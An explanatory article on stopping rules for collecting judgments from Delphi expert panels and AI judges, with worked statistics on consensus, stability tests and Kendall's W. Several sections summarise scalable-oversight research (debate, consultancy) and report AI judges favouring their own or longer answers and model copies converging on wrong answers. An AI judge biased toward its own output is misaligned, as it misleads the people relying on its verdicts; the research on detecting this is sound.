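# Stopping rules for collecting human and AI judgments

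## What does it mean to have enough judgments?

A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, that ends the collection of judgments. A judgment is one answer, rating, ranking or verdict from a person or an AI model. Medical societies collect judgments from specialists when they write treatment guidelines. Companies collect them from workers who label photographs and text, and AI developers increasingly collect them from language models that grade other language models' output. None of these activities has a natural end, because the organization can always ask one more specialist or worker, or run the grader again.

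A simple rule might be to question a panel repeatedly until 75% of its members give the same answer, but never more than three times. The limit of three is a cap, which is the largest number of judgments or rounds that the organisers allow, regardless of the other criteria.

Researchers need to choose a stopping rule in advance. MacFarlane and Zierhut (2025), in *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, compare this choice to setting a hypothesis and an acceptable error rate before an experiment. Researchers who leave the rule open end up making arbitrary decisions halfway through. The same principle applies in clinical trials. EUPATI's *Group sequential design* explains that, before a trial starts, investigators must document and explain the reasons for which it could end early. Without that commitment, researchers can watch the answers arrive and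 stop when the results happen to support the conclusion they hoped for.

A stopping rule can fail by ending collection too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the example of an AI model that succeeds at a task on only 1% of attempts. If the task is dangerous, the evaluator needs to find those rare successes. But there is about a 60% chance that fifty independent attempts will all fail (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6), and an evaluator who stopped after fifty identical results might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

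The opposite failure is to collect judgments that don't change the result. Pilditch, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculates that a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each and five repetitions per question takes a million calls to a single model. He built a rule that stops sampling once an estimate is precise enough and tried it in nine settings of about 2,000 planned trials each. He ran every trial, then calculated what the score would have been if the rule had stopped the run. The rule would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tests with fewer planned trials would leave fewer to cut. Because he compared each result with the score from the full run, the experiment measured how much the extra trials changed the score, not whether the full run measured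 the right thing.

### Expert panels, AI judges and scalable oversight

Much of the thinking about when to stop comes from the Delphi study, a survey in which anonymous experts answer the same questions once in each of several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that its purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

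MacFarlane and Zierhut list four defining features of Delphi: anonymity, repetition, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answer. Anonymity keeps junior members from deferring to senior ones and lets people change their minds without losing face. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which experts filled in four successive questionnaires, and the organisers invited anyone whose estimate lay outside the middle half of the answers to defend or reconsider it. Organisers usually turn to Delphi because hard evidence is missing, so they seldom have correct answers to check against when they decide whether to stop.

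*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes AI judging as common in the evaluation of language models (LLMs), where a researcher must choose, for each new batch of answers, between calling a whole panel of AI judges and stopping after one cheap check. AI judges are fast, but they have biases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which strong AI judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, but also favoured answers in a particular position, longer answers and their own answers.

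The problem is harder when the work being judged is beyond the judge's own ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers proposed methods for doing this. In advocate debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong. A critique round is simpler than debate. A person or model looks for flaws in the work, and the judge then weighs the objections.

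All of these methods use judgments or arguments, so they need a stopping rule. Most of what researchers know about the methods comes from experiments. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss how people might supervise AI systems that carry out safety research. They name the Delphi method, which uses expert panels, as one way to improve human judgment directly, but doubt that it would be enough because even well-organised human judgment has limits.

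### Errors and the statistics that describe them

Whether another judgment helps depends on the kind of error in the judgments already collected. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate systematic error with a team at a shooting range whose five shots all land close together and away from the bull's-eye. Another shot from the team would probably land in the same wrong spot.

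Suppose that an essay deserves 60 points, that teachers' marks scatter around their own average with a standard deviation of 10, and that every teacher is 5 points too generous. If *n* teachers mark it separately, the expected squared error of their average is

5² + 10²/*n*.

This comes to 50 with four teachers and 26 with a hundred. Adding teachers shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the average converges on 65.

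Errors in yes-or-no verdicts are usually divided into false positives and false negatives. When a judge checks whether an answer is correct, a false positive approves a wrong answer and a false negative rejects a right one. The two can do different amounts of harm. Elasky and colleagues point out that if developers train an AI model on the verdicts, false positives teach it that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false negatives only withhold a reward it had earned.

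*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Suppose ten people compare two answers and nine prefer the same one. On the hypothesis that each person chose by tossing a coin, the p-value is about 0.02. This means that a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time if the hypothesis were true, not that the hypothesis has a 2% probability of being true.

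A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the quantity of interest. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true value 95% of the time over many valid uses. Collecting more marks for the essay would narrow the interval around 65, and the true value of 60 would eventually fall outside it.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Statistical procedures can also be miscalibrated. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time contained it about 80% of the time.

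### Three situations

Greenland and colleagues stress that p-values and confidence intervals depend on assumptions about how researchers collected the data, including whether they looked at interim results before deciding what to do next. These assumptions fit some ways of collecting judgments far better than others.

The standard formulas suit independent judgments of the same item, such as the marks of twenty teachers who never see one another's marks. Each mark adds information that the others lack. Pilditch sets two conditions for his own rule. The organisers should present the items in random order, and the observations should be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect what one expects to see. Judging separately does not guarantee independence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, all by the same AI system, each giving evidence that a new model is safe. If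 all ten rest on one unproven theory of how such models behave, they can all be wrong together, and a reader who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

When participants see each other's answers between rounds, as in a Delphi study, the answers are no longer exchangeable. Thirty experts who answer three times produce ninety answers, but each expert's second answer is partly a reaction to everybody's first. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that opinions in RAND's exercises usually converged, mainly between the first round and the second. A formula for independent judgments turns that smaller spread into a narrower interval, whatever caused the convergence. Good arguments may have caused it, but MacFarlane and Zierhut also describe majorities that pull minorities towards a wrong answer, dissenters who drop out, and tired panellists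 who agree with the majority to end the study.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured the effect in AI models. Three copies of the same model answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and responded again, for up to twelve rounds. In a control condition the copies reconsidered the question equally often without any contact. The researchers then estimated the effective number of judges: the number of fully independent judges who would give as much information as the actual, correlated ones. For three judges it is

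3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one judge's being right and another's. If they err independently, ρ is 0 and the result is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and three judges are worth one.

On questions that had divided the three copies at the start, the effective number of independent judges was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of contact, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without contact. Anyone who put those three final votes into a formula for independent judges would therefore be counting roughly one opinion three times. In shorter runs of three rounds, contact also raised the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Batra and colleagues tested three fairly small models, so the exact figures may differ for larger ones.

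The formulas also fail for arguments by advocates. A lawyer's speech is material for somebody else's verdict, and the lawyer chose it for its effect. A debate may have ten speeches but only one judgment, so there is no sample from which to compute an interval. The arguments are also not a neutral selection of the evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) explains that a judge may confirm a claim that is true and still adopt an interpretation of the evidence that a debater chose strategically. A stable opinion is a poor guide to whether the next speech will matter, because nine speeches may leave the judge's opinion unchanged and the tenth may produce a receipt that disproves an alibi. Long exchanges can also add nothing. Elasky and colleagues measured no change in their AI judges' performance when they removed the rebuttals.

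### Five signals for stopping

The simplest rule is to fix the number of judgments in advance. A homeowner might decide to get three quotes for a new roof and stop at three, whatever the roofers say. Delphi organisers often fix the number of rounds in the same way, and MacFarlane and Zierhut cite a review in which 71% of studies did so. This kind of rule is easy to plan and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't depend on the answers. Most homeowners who got quotes of $9,000, $10,000 and $24,000 would want a fourth.

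If a family stops discussing which film to watch once four of its five members name the same one, it is using agreement as its signal to stop. In expert surveys, consensus is the degree to which participants give the same answer in one round. The studies that MacFarlane and Zierhut list commonly required more than 70%, 75% or 80% of the panel to agree.

A rule can instead use stability, the degree to which answers stay the same from one round to the next. Suppose a family votes every Sunday on where to spend the summer. If the same three members choose the mountains and the same two choose the sea three weeks in a row, further voting is probably pointless, even though the family is as divided as it was at the start.

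A rule based on accumulated evidence keeps a running total and stops when the total crosses a limit. A tennis game at deuce works this way, ending when one player leads by two points, which may take two more points or twenty. Statisticians have built tests on this idea that control the error rate. This control is essential because repeatedly checking the data and stopping at a favourable result can greatly increase false positives, according to FORRT's *Optional Stopping*. Pilditch distinguishes rules that stop when the evidence favours one hypothesis over another from rules that stop when the estimate is precise enough. His own rule is the second kind, and a typical setting ends sampling once the interval is narrower than 5 percentage points.

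The last signal is whether the next judgment is worth its cost. Someone selling an old car might accept a free second valuation, but would not pay $200 for one that could raise the price by $50 at most. This is the most complete of the five signals and the hardest to use, because it requires estimating what a judgment will change before anyone has made it. Pilditch's rule includes a rough substitute. It tracks how fast the interval is narrowing and stops when the narrowing has almost ceased, but it does not account for the cost of a trial.

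Researchers often combine signals when deciding to stop. In one Delphi study that MacFarlane and Zierhut list, forty participants in a genome-sequencing project rated the ways their results might be personally useful. The organisers said they stopped after two rounds because few answers were still changing and participants were dropping out.

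## Should an expert panel stop when it agrees or when opinions stop changing?

Suppose twenty cardiologists rate a draft treatment guideline in several rounds, and in the last two rounds the same ten support it and the same ten oppose it. If the stopping rule requires 75% agreement, the organisers must send out another questionnaire, but if it only requires opinions to be stable, they can stop and report the disagreement as a finding. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about which rule is better.

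### Rules that require agreement

Most organisers measure agreement as a percentage. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 health Delphi studies published between January 2018 and April 2021. In 81% of them, consensus meant that a certain percentage of the panel gave the same or a similar answer. The cut-off ranged from 40% to 100%.

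The percentage agreement depends on which answers the organisers treat as the same. Some studies count a single point on the rating scale, but more count two neighbouring points together, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Lange and colleagues that applied a 75% cut-off to scales of three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least. But the definition of consensus also covered a different number of points on each scale, so scale length may not explain the result.

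Another common measure is the interquartile range, the distance spanned by the middle half of the answers. If the middle half of a panel gives ratings between 6 and 8, the interquartile range is 2. This measure ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. If sixteen of twenty experts rate a treatment 8 and the other four rate it 1, the interquartile range is 0, although a fifth of the panel thinks the treatment is very poor.

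*Consensus measurement in Delphi studies* (von der Gracht, 2012) identified 15 types of measure that researchers had used for consensus or stability, and found mistakes in some of their statistical tests. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a panel "reached consensus" unless they know how consensus was defined.

### A stable split is also a result

M. Scheibe, M. Skutsch and J. Schofer criticised consensus rules in a chapter of *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975). A typical rule of the time ended the study once the interquartile range was no larger than two units on a ten-unit scale. Scheibe and her co-authors objected that such a rule wastes most of the information in the answers. A panel that divides into two camps never meets the rule, yet the division may be the study's most important finding. They also argued that, because opinions in a Delphi study tend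 to converge, organisers should take a special interest in any group of experts that resists converging.

Another chapter of the same book shows what an organiser can learn from disagreement. Nancy Goldstein describes a 1970 Delphi study on the future of the American steel industry, in which experts rated the validity of 667 assumptions. The group judged 135 of them "not determinable". For 73 of the 135, the ratings were widely spread, so the verdict averaged opposing opinions rather than reflecting shared uncertainty. One of the disputed assumptions was that critical shortages of nickel would recur. A conventional committee studied the same industry at the same time and issued unanimous conclusions without mentioning any disagreements, so steelmakers could not learn from its report which forecasts experts disputed.

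*Stability and Agreement Criteria for the Termination of Delphi Studies* (Dajani, Sincoff and Talley, 1979) also makes stability the condition for ending a study. Organisers first establish that the answers have stopped changing and only then describe how much the panel agrees. The study can end with a unanimous answer, a majority, a plurality (the largest group, but less than half), two opposing camps or a scatter of individual views.

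Checking stability first also guards against agreement that does not last. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (Holey, Feeley and colleagues, 2007) reports a three-round study in which twelve students of nursing, physiotherapy and occupational therapy judged eight statements about teamwork. Ten students answered the second round, and seven of them agreed with the third statement. A rule that required 70% agreement would have stopped there. In the third round the two absent students returned and both disagreed. Seven students still agreed, but they made up 58% of the panel.

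The best argument for consensus rules is that some panels have to produce a single recommendation. A hospital can't follow a guideline that half the panel supports and half opposes. This justifies requiring agreement before issuing a recommendation, but it doesn't justify continuing to ask the same people the same question. A medical society could refuse to publish any recommendation with less than 75% support and still end the survey once opinions have stopped changing. Other panels don't need agreement. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (Shang, 2023) describes the policy Delphi, in which the organisers encourage disagreement and explore the reasons for it.

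### What organisers do in practice

Few health researchers follow the advice to check stability. Of the 287 studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 30% ended after a set number of rounds, 23% ended when the panel reached consensus and 9% ended when its judgments were stable. Another 1% used other criteria, and 46% did not make their criterion clear. The figures total more than 100% because some studies used several criteria. Among the 155 studies whose criterion was clear, about one in six used stability.

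Reporting in the field as a whole is probably worse than these figures suggest, because Schifano and Niederberger included only studies that sought consensus and explained how they had defined it. They excluded 194 of 490 candidates because the papers didn't make clear either how consensus was defined or whether the study had the basic features of a Delphi.

Even among the included studies, only 36% reported defining consensus in advance. Eight defined it afterwards, and 61% did not report when they defined it, so readers cannot tell whether those studies' organisers chose the threshold to fit the answers.

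Most studies are also so short that stability is hard to check. In the review, 54% of studies had three rounds and 36% had two, while the longest had eight. *Applying the Delphi Method*, a review of healthcare studies, also found that most used two or three rounds fixed in advance. Two rounds allow only one comparison. If the organisers use the first round to collect ideas through open questions, as 22% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review did, a two-round study has only one set of ratings and nothing to compare it with.

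Organisers often make the problem worse by removing questions from later rounds once the panel agrees on them. This shortens the questionnaire, but Schifano and Niederberger point out that nobody can then check whether the agreement would have lasted.

*Guidelines for designing and conducting Delphi consensus studies* (Hohmann, Beaufils and Beiderbeck, 2025) recommends a limit of three rounds and a target of at least 80% consensus in the last. The advice comes from a Delphi study of experts, so it reflects what those experts believe and does not show that three rounds work better than four.

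### Agreement through fatigue and dropout

One reason to limit the number of rounds is that extra rounds may produce agreement without persuading anybody. Survey researchers call it satisficing when someone gives an answer just good enough to get through a questionnaire. Schifano and Niederberger say an expert in a Delphi study might do this by choosing the middle of the scale to avoid taking a position, or by siding with the majority to end the survey. They recommend at most three rounds, partly to keep participants motivated.

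The evidence for this worry is indirect. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer had 21 participants rate goals for a new transport link, then asked them about the experience. Participants whose third-round ratings were closer to the most common rating tended to be less satisfied with the process. They also reported more difficulty exchanging ideas through the feedback, which was mostly charts of the group's ratings. The researchers suspected that anonymity had let some people move their ratings toward the group's without changing their minds. But they acknowledged that they could not separate cause from effect, and 21 people are too few to settle the question.

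A target for consensus may also influence the answers. According to Schifano and Niederberger, an experiment by Barrios and colleagues found that participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. But Schifano and Niederberger knew of no study that had measured how the number of rounds or the stopping criterion affects individual judgments. Fatigue could explain some of the agreement in late rounds, but nobody knows how much. Additional rounds may also increase agreement without making the panel more accurate.

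A stability rule does not solve this problem, because an expert who copies last month's answers to save time looks perfectly stable. Schifano and Niederberger mention the option of stopping when participants write fewer comments, but that does not help either, since people stop commenting both when they have nothing to add and when they have lost interest.

The content of participants' comments can be more useful than the amount they write. In Holey and colleagues' study, the share of students who agreed with the fifth statement changed little, from 67% to 70% to 75%. But their comments in the third round raised new themes, which the researchers took as a sign that opinions had not settled.

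Dropout can increase agreement even if nobody changes their mind. If 14 of 20 experts support a proposal and three of the six opponents leave before the next round, support rises from 70% to 82%. Shang reports dropout rates between 0% and 92% in Delphi studies. Schifano and Niederberger found that, in studies whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19% fewer participants than the first.

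Organisers can limit the damage from dropout by measuring change only among experts who answered both rounds, and by reporting the last known opinions of those who left. They can also keep inviting people who missed a round. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment by Boel and colleagues in which this produced a response rate of 61%, compared with 46% when the organisers invited only those who had answered the previous round.

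### How to measure change between rounds

The measure that Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer proposed compares the distribution of answers in two rounds. The organisers count how many people chose each rating in each round, take the difference for each rating and add up the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs. They then divide the total by two, because a person who moves from 6 to 7 lowers one count and raises another. Finally, they divide by the number of participants:

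change = (sum of the differences) / (2 × number of participants).

The 21 participants in the transport study rated each goal from 1 to 9. For one goal, the differences between the first two rounds added up to 12, which gives a change of 12/42, or 29%. Between the second and third rounds they added up to 4, or 10%. The researchers treated any change below 15% as stable, so this goal and seven of the other eight had settled by the third round. The change for the remaining goal rose from 24% to 33%.

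The 15% limit came from the same experiment, in which about 15% of the people who had given the most common rating moved away from it in the next round. The researchers took this as the amount of movement to expect even when opinion is not really shifting, but acknowledged that no statistical theory supported the limit. It is also based on one small group. In addition, the 15% is the share of individuals who moved, but the limit is applied to the net change in the group, in which opposite moves cancel out.

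Most experts on a panel can change their ratings without changing the group's overall distribution. Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, give made-up ratings from eight experts in two rounds. Seven of the eight changed their rating, but both rounds had one 1, one 2, three 3s, two 4s and one 5, so Scheibe's measure of change is 0%. Scheibe and her co-authors preferred to compare distributions because they cared about the group's opinion. Comparing distributions is reasonable if the organisers only want a summary of that opinion, but risky if they want to know whether the experts have made up their minds, because the next set of changes might not cancel out.

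Kalaian and Kasim also describe the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by their average. Organisers calculate it for each round and treat a small difference between rounds as a sign of stability. Kalaian and Kasim do not say how small the difference should be, and they mistakenly treat a small difference as a sign of consensus too. If half a panel answers 1 and the other half answers 5 in both rounds, the coefficient does not change, but the panel is as divided as it could be.

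#### Tests that look for a difference

Several statistical tests start by assuming that opinions have not changed overall. If the result is not statistically significant (usually a p-value above 0.05), the organisers conclude that opinions are stable and stop the panel.

The paired t-test applies this reasoning to the average change in the experts' ratings. It divides the average change by its standard error, which is how much that average would typically vary by chance. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, an alternative for small panels and lopsided distributions, ranks the changes by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. For the eight experts above, it gives p = 0.93. Only one of them had kept the same rating, but Kalaian and Kasim conclude that there was little change and that the organisers should drop the question.

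The McNemar test is for yes-or-no questions. If *A* experts switch from no to yes and *D* switch from yes to no, the test statistic is

(*A* − *D*)² / (*A* + *D*).

A common correction for small samples subtracts 1 from the difference between *A* and *D* before squaring it. The change is significant at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84.

Suppose three members of a ten-person panel support a proposal in one round and five others join them in the next, raising support from 30% to 80%. With the correction, the statistic is (5 − 1)²/5 = 3.2, which is below 3.84. Opinion therefore counts as stable under this rule, even though half the panel has switched to supporting the proposal.

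#### Tests that look for a connection

A correlation coefficient measures whether the experts who gave high ratings in one round also gave high ratings in the next. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no such relationship. Pearson's coefficient uses the ratings themselves, while Spearman's uses their ranks. Kalaian and Kasim recommend stopping if the correlation between rounds is high, and in their worked example they test whether it differs significantly from zero.

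The organisers continue after a significant result in a difference test, but stop after one in a correlation test.

A correlation and a paired t-test can lead to opposite decisions about the same panel. In Kalaian and Kasim's correlation example, six experts rate a question twice. Four raise their rating by one point, one keeps the same rating and one lowers it by two points. Kalaian and Kasim report a Spearman correlation of 0.77, below the 0.83 needed for significance, and conclude that the panel needs another round. They calculated this figure from differences in ratings instead of differences in ranks. The correct value is about 0.63, which is also too low, so the decision is the same. But a paired t-test on the same ratings finds no significant change (p ≈ 0.53), and by that test the organisers should stop.

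Correlation also misses a shift that every expert shares. If they all raise their ratings by one point, Pearson's correlation between the two rounds is still 1.

Kappa avoids this problem because it measures how often the answers match, after subtracting the matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Researchers often use kappa to measure agreement between two judges, but Holey and colleagues used it to compare each participant's answers in one round with their answers in the next. They chose a weighted version, which counts moving a statement from second to third place in importance as a smaller change than moving it from second to eighth. Kappa was higher between the second and third rounds than between the first and second for five of the eight statements, and lower for the other three. The researchers saw a trend towards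 stability, but they had also reworded some statements between rounds to move towards consensus, so some of the changes may reflect the new wording.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose 19 of 20 experts vote yes in each of two rounds, but a different person votes no each time. Eighteen of the 20 experts (90%) keep the same vote. But chance alone would produce about 90.5% agreement, so kappa is −0.05, which would normally be interpreted as no consistency. Something similar may have happened in Holey and colleagues' study, where the statement that the group ranked as most important in every round had the lowest kappa between the first two rounds, 0.31.

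Holey and colleagues developed their approach partly because they rejected the chi-square test that Dajani, Sincoff and Talley had proposed. That test compares the number of people who gave each answer with the number expected if answers did not depend on the round. Holey and colleagues objected that it tests whether answers and rounds are independent, not whether answers are stable from one round to the next.

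Among Kalaian and Kasim's eight experts, seven ratings changed between rounds, but the count for each rating stayed the same, so the chi-square statistic is zero. The test also treats the two rounds as if different people had answered them. The objection is weaker for someone who, like Scheibe, wants to know only whether the whole group's distribution has changed.

### Eleven experts who changed their minds

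Kalaian and Kasim illustrate the paired t-test with eleven made-up experts who rate the same question twice on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Only the fourth expert gave the same rating in both rounds, and six of the eleven changed their ratings by at least two points. The average rose from 2.73 to 3.55, and the standard deviation rose from 1.10 to 1.57, so the experts' ratings were further apart in the second round.

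A consensus rule based on the interquartile range could have ended this study after the first round, when the middle half of the ratings lay between 2 and 3 on a five-point scale. That range is proportionally as narrow as the two units on a ten-unit scale that Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer mention. If the organisers had stopped there, they would have reported a moderately negative consensus just before most of the panel abandoned that view.

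The t-test would have ended the study after the second round. The average change is 0.82 with a standard error of 0.57, so *t* = 0.82/0.57 ≈ 1.44 and *p* = 0.18. Kalaian and Kasim subtract the second round from the first, so their *t* is negative. They conclude that there was little change and that the organisers should remove the question from the third round.

A high p-value shows only that the data are compatible with no average change, and they may be equally compatible with a large one. The 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from −0.45 to 2.09, and its upper end is more than half the scale's range. With so few experts and such varied changes, the test was unlikely to detect anything smaller than a very large average change.

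Other measures give conflicting results for the same ratings:

| Measure | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | p = 0.18 | Stop |
| Wilcoxon test | p ≈ 0.15 | Stop |
| Difference in coefficient of variation | 0.04 | Stop, if 0.04 counts as small |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.04 | Continue |
| Spearman's correlation | −0.02 | Continue |
| Weighted kappa | −0.02 | Continue |
| Scheibe's measure | 55% | Continue |

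The correlations and kappa are all close to zero, so an expert's first rating barely predicted the second. Scheibe's measure is more than three times the 15% limit.

The coefficient of variation barely changed because the average and the standard deviation both increased. The result also depends on which end of the scale stands for "strongly agree", an arbitrary choice that should not affect a measure of stability. If the organisers had reversed the scale, so that 5 became 1 and 4 became 2, the experts' opinions would have been the same, but the difference in the coefficient would have been 0.30 instead of 0.04.

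Kalaian and Kasim advise organisers to use the t-test only with at least 30 experts, although their example has eleven. If 33 experts had answered in the same proportions as these eleven, the average change would still be 0.82, but the p-value would be about 0.015 and the organisers would continue. A rule that stops when the difference is not significant therefore lets small panels stop more easily than large ones. Dropout can also make stopping easier, because each departure makes a real change harder to detect.

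A correlation test can count opinions as stable even when ratings in one round only weakly predict those in the next. In a panel of 100 experts, a correlation of only 0.20 between rounds is statistically significant. Under a rule that stops at any significant correlation, the panel would stop even though the first ratings would account for only 4% of the variation in the second.

Kalaian and Kasim recommend combining evidence from as many methods as possible, but that doesn't help when the methods disagree, as they do here. The organisers need to decide which kind of change matters before they choose a test. If they plan to publish only the average rating, they might accept some changes in individual ratings, but if they want to report how many experts support a proposal, they need to know whether people are still switching between support and opposition.

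### Testing for stability instead of change

An equivalence test assumes that opinions have changed until the data show that any change is small, rather than assuming that they are stable until the data show otherwise. The organisers first choose a margin, the largest average change they would be willing to ignore. They then test two hypotheses, that the average rose by at least that margin and that it fell by at least that margin, and stop only if they can reject both.

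At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

Suppose the margin in the eleven-expert study had been half a point. The 90% interval for the average change runs from −0.21 to 1.85, which rules out a fall of half a point but not a rise of that size, so the panel could not stop. The observed average change of 0.82 is itself larger than the margin.

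A steadier panel of the same size can pass the test. If eight experts keep their rating, two raise it by one point and one lowers it by one point, the average change is 0.09 points and its 90% interval runs from −0.20 to 0.39. The organisers can stop because the whole interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

The right margin depends on how the organisers will use the answer, so no statistical method can choose it for them. A margin of half a point may be harmless if they only want to separate popular proposals from unpopular ones. It is too wide if they will adopt every proposal that averages above 3.5 and the one being rated currently averages 3.6. As with any stopping rule, the organisers should set the margin in advance.

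The calculation treats the experts' changes as independent, but they have all read the same summary of the previous round, so the interval could understate the true uncertainty. It also treats the panel as a random sample from a larger group of experts, although organisers rarely choose panels at random. Organisers who care only about the opinions of these eleven people don't need a test, because they already know that the average rose by 0.82.

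An equivalence test for the average can also miss changes that cancel out. In a hypothetical panel of eighty, made up of ten copies of Kalaian and Kasim's eight experts, seventy people change their rating, but the average stays the same. The 90% interval for the average change runs from about −0.26 to 0.26, so the panel passes with a margin of half a point. Organisers who care about individual opinions should add a second condition, such as a limit on the share of experts who move by two points or more. In the eleven-expert panel, that share was 55%.

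The main drawback of an equivalence test is that small panels may never pass. If individual changes vary as much as they did among the eleven experts, the organisers would need about 41 experts to pass with a margin of half a point, even if the average had not moved. Half the Delphi studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review had 26 or fewer participants in the final round. A small panel whose members keep changing their minds will often reach the maximum number of rounds before it can show that its opinions are stable. The organisers can still stop there, but they should report that they did not show that opinions were stable, and publish the ratings from the last two rounds.

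## What does Kendall's W show, and when is it high enough to stop?

Some panels rank a list of items instead of rating each item separately. A charity might ask its advisers to put ten projects in order of urgency, or an AI company might ask several language models to order chatbots from best to worst. Kendall's W, or the coefficient of concordance, measures how similar the judges' orders are. It is 1 if all the judges rank the items in the same order, and 0 if every item's ranks add up to the same total.

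Some organisers stop once W is high, and others stop once it is statistically significant. The two rules can lead to opposite decisions.

### How to calculate W

Suppose *m* judges each rank *n* items from 1 (best) to *n* (worst), and the organisers add up the ranks that each item received. If the judges agree, the totals are far apart, because the favourite collects only first places and the least popular item only last places. If they disagree, the totals are close together. *S* measures this spread. It is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. Then

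W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)).

The formula divides *S* by the largest value it could have with that many judges and items. Here is an example with three judges and four items:

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so *S* = 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35 and W = 420/540 ≈ 0.78. More than half of *S* comes from item D, which all three judges ranked last. The judges disagree on the best item, with two choosing A and one choosing B, so a W of 0.78 is a poor reason to stop if the panel has to pick a winner.

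Judges who cannot separate two items give both of them the average of the ranks they would have filled, so two items tied for first place each get 1.5. Ties lower the largest possible *S*, and a corrected formula allows for this:

W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*) − *mT*).

*T* is the sum of *t*³ − *t* over every group of tied items in every judge's ranking, where *t* is the number of items in the group. If judge 3 had tied A and B, *S* would be 37.5, *T* would be 2³ − 2 = 6 and W would be 450/522 ≈ 0.86.

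W is also linked to Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings at a time. The average correlation over all pairs of judges is

(*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1).

In the example, the correlations between the three pairs of judges are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Their average, 0.67, is noticeably lower than W. The gap matters most in small panels. If judges rank at random, their average correlation is about 0, but W averages 1/*m*, which is 0.5 for two judges, 0.33 for three and 0.02 for fifty. So the same W indicates less agreement in a small panel than in a large one.

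### A significant W can mean almost no agreement

The usual significance test starts from the hypothesis that the judges ranked the items independently. Researchers compare the test statistic, *m*(*n* − 1)W, with the chi-square distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which approximates the distribution that random rankings would produce. The table applies the test to the three judges above and to a hypothetical panel of fifty.

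| | 3 judges, 4 items | 50 judges, 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Average correlation | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| Test statistic | 7.0 | 22.5 |
| Needed for significance at the 5% level | 7.8 | 16.9 |
| p-value | 0.07 | 0.007 |

The fifty judges barely agree, but their W is statistically significant. The three judges have a much higher W that isn't significant. A rule that stops at a significant W would therefore stop the large panel and send the small panel back for another round.

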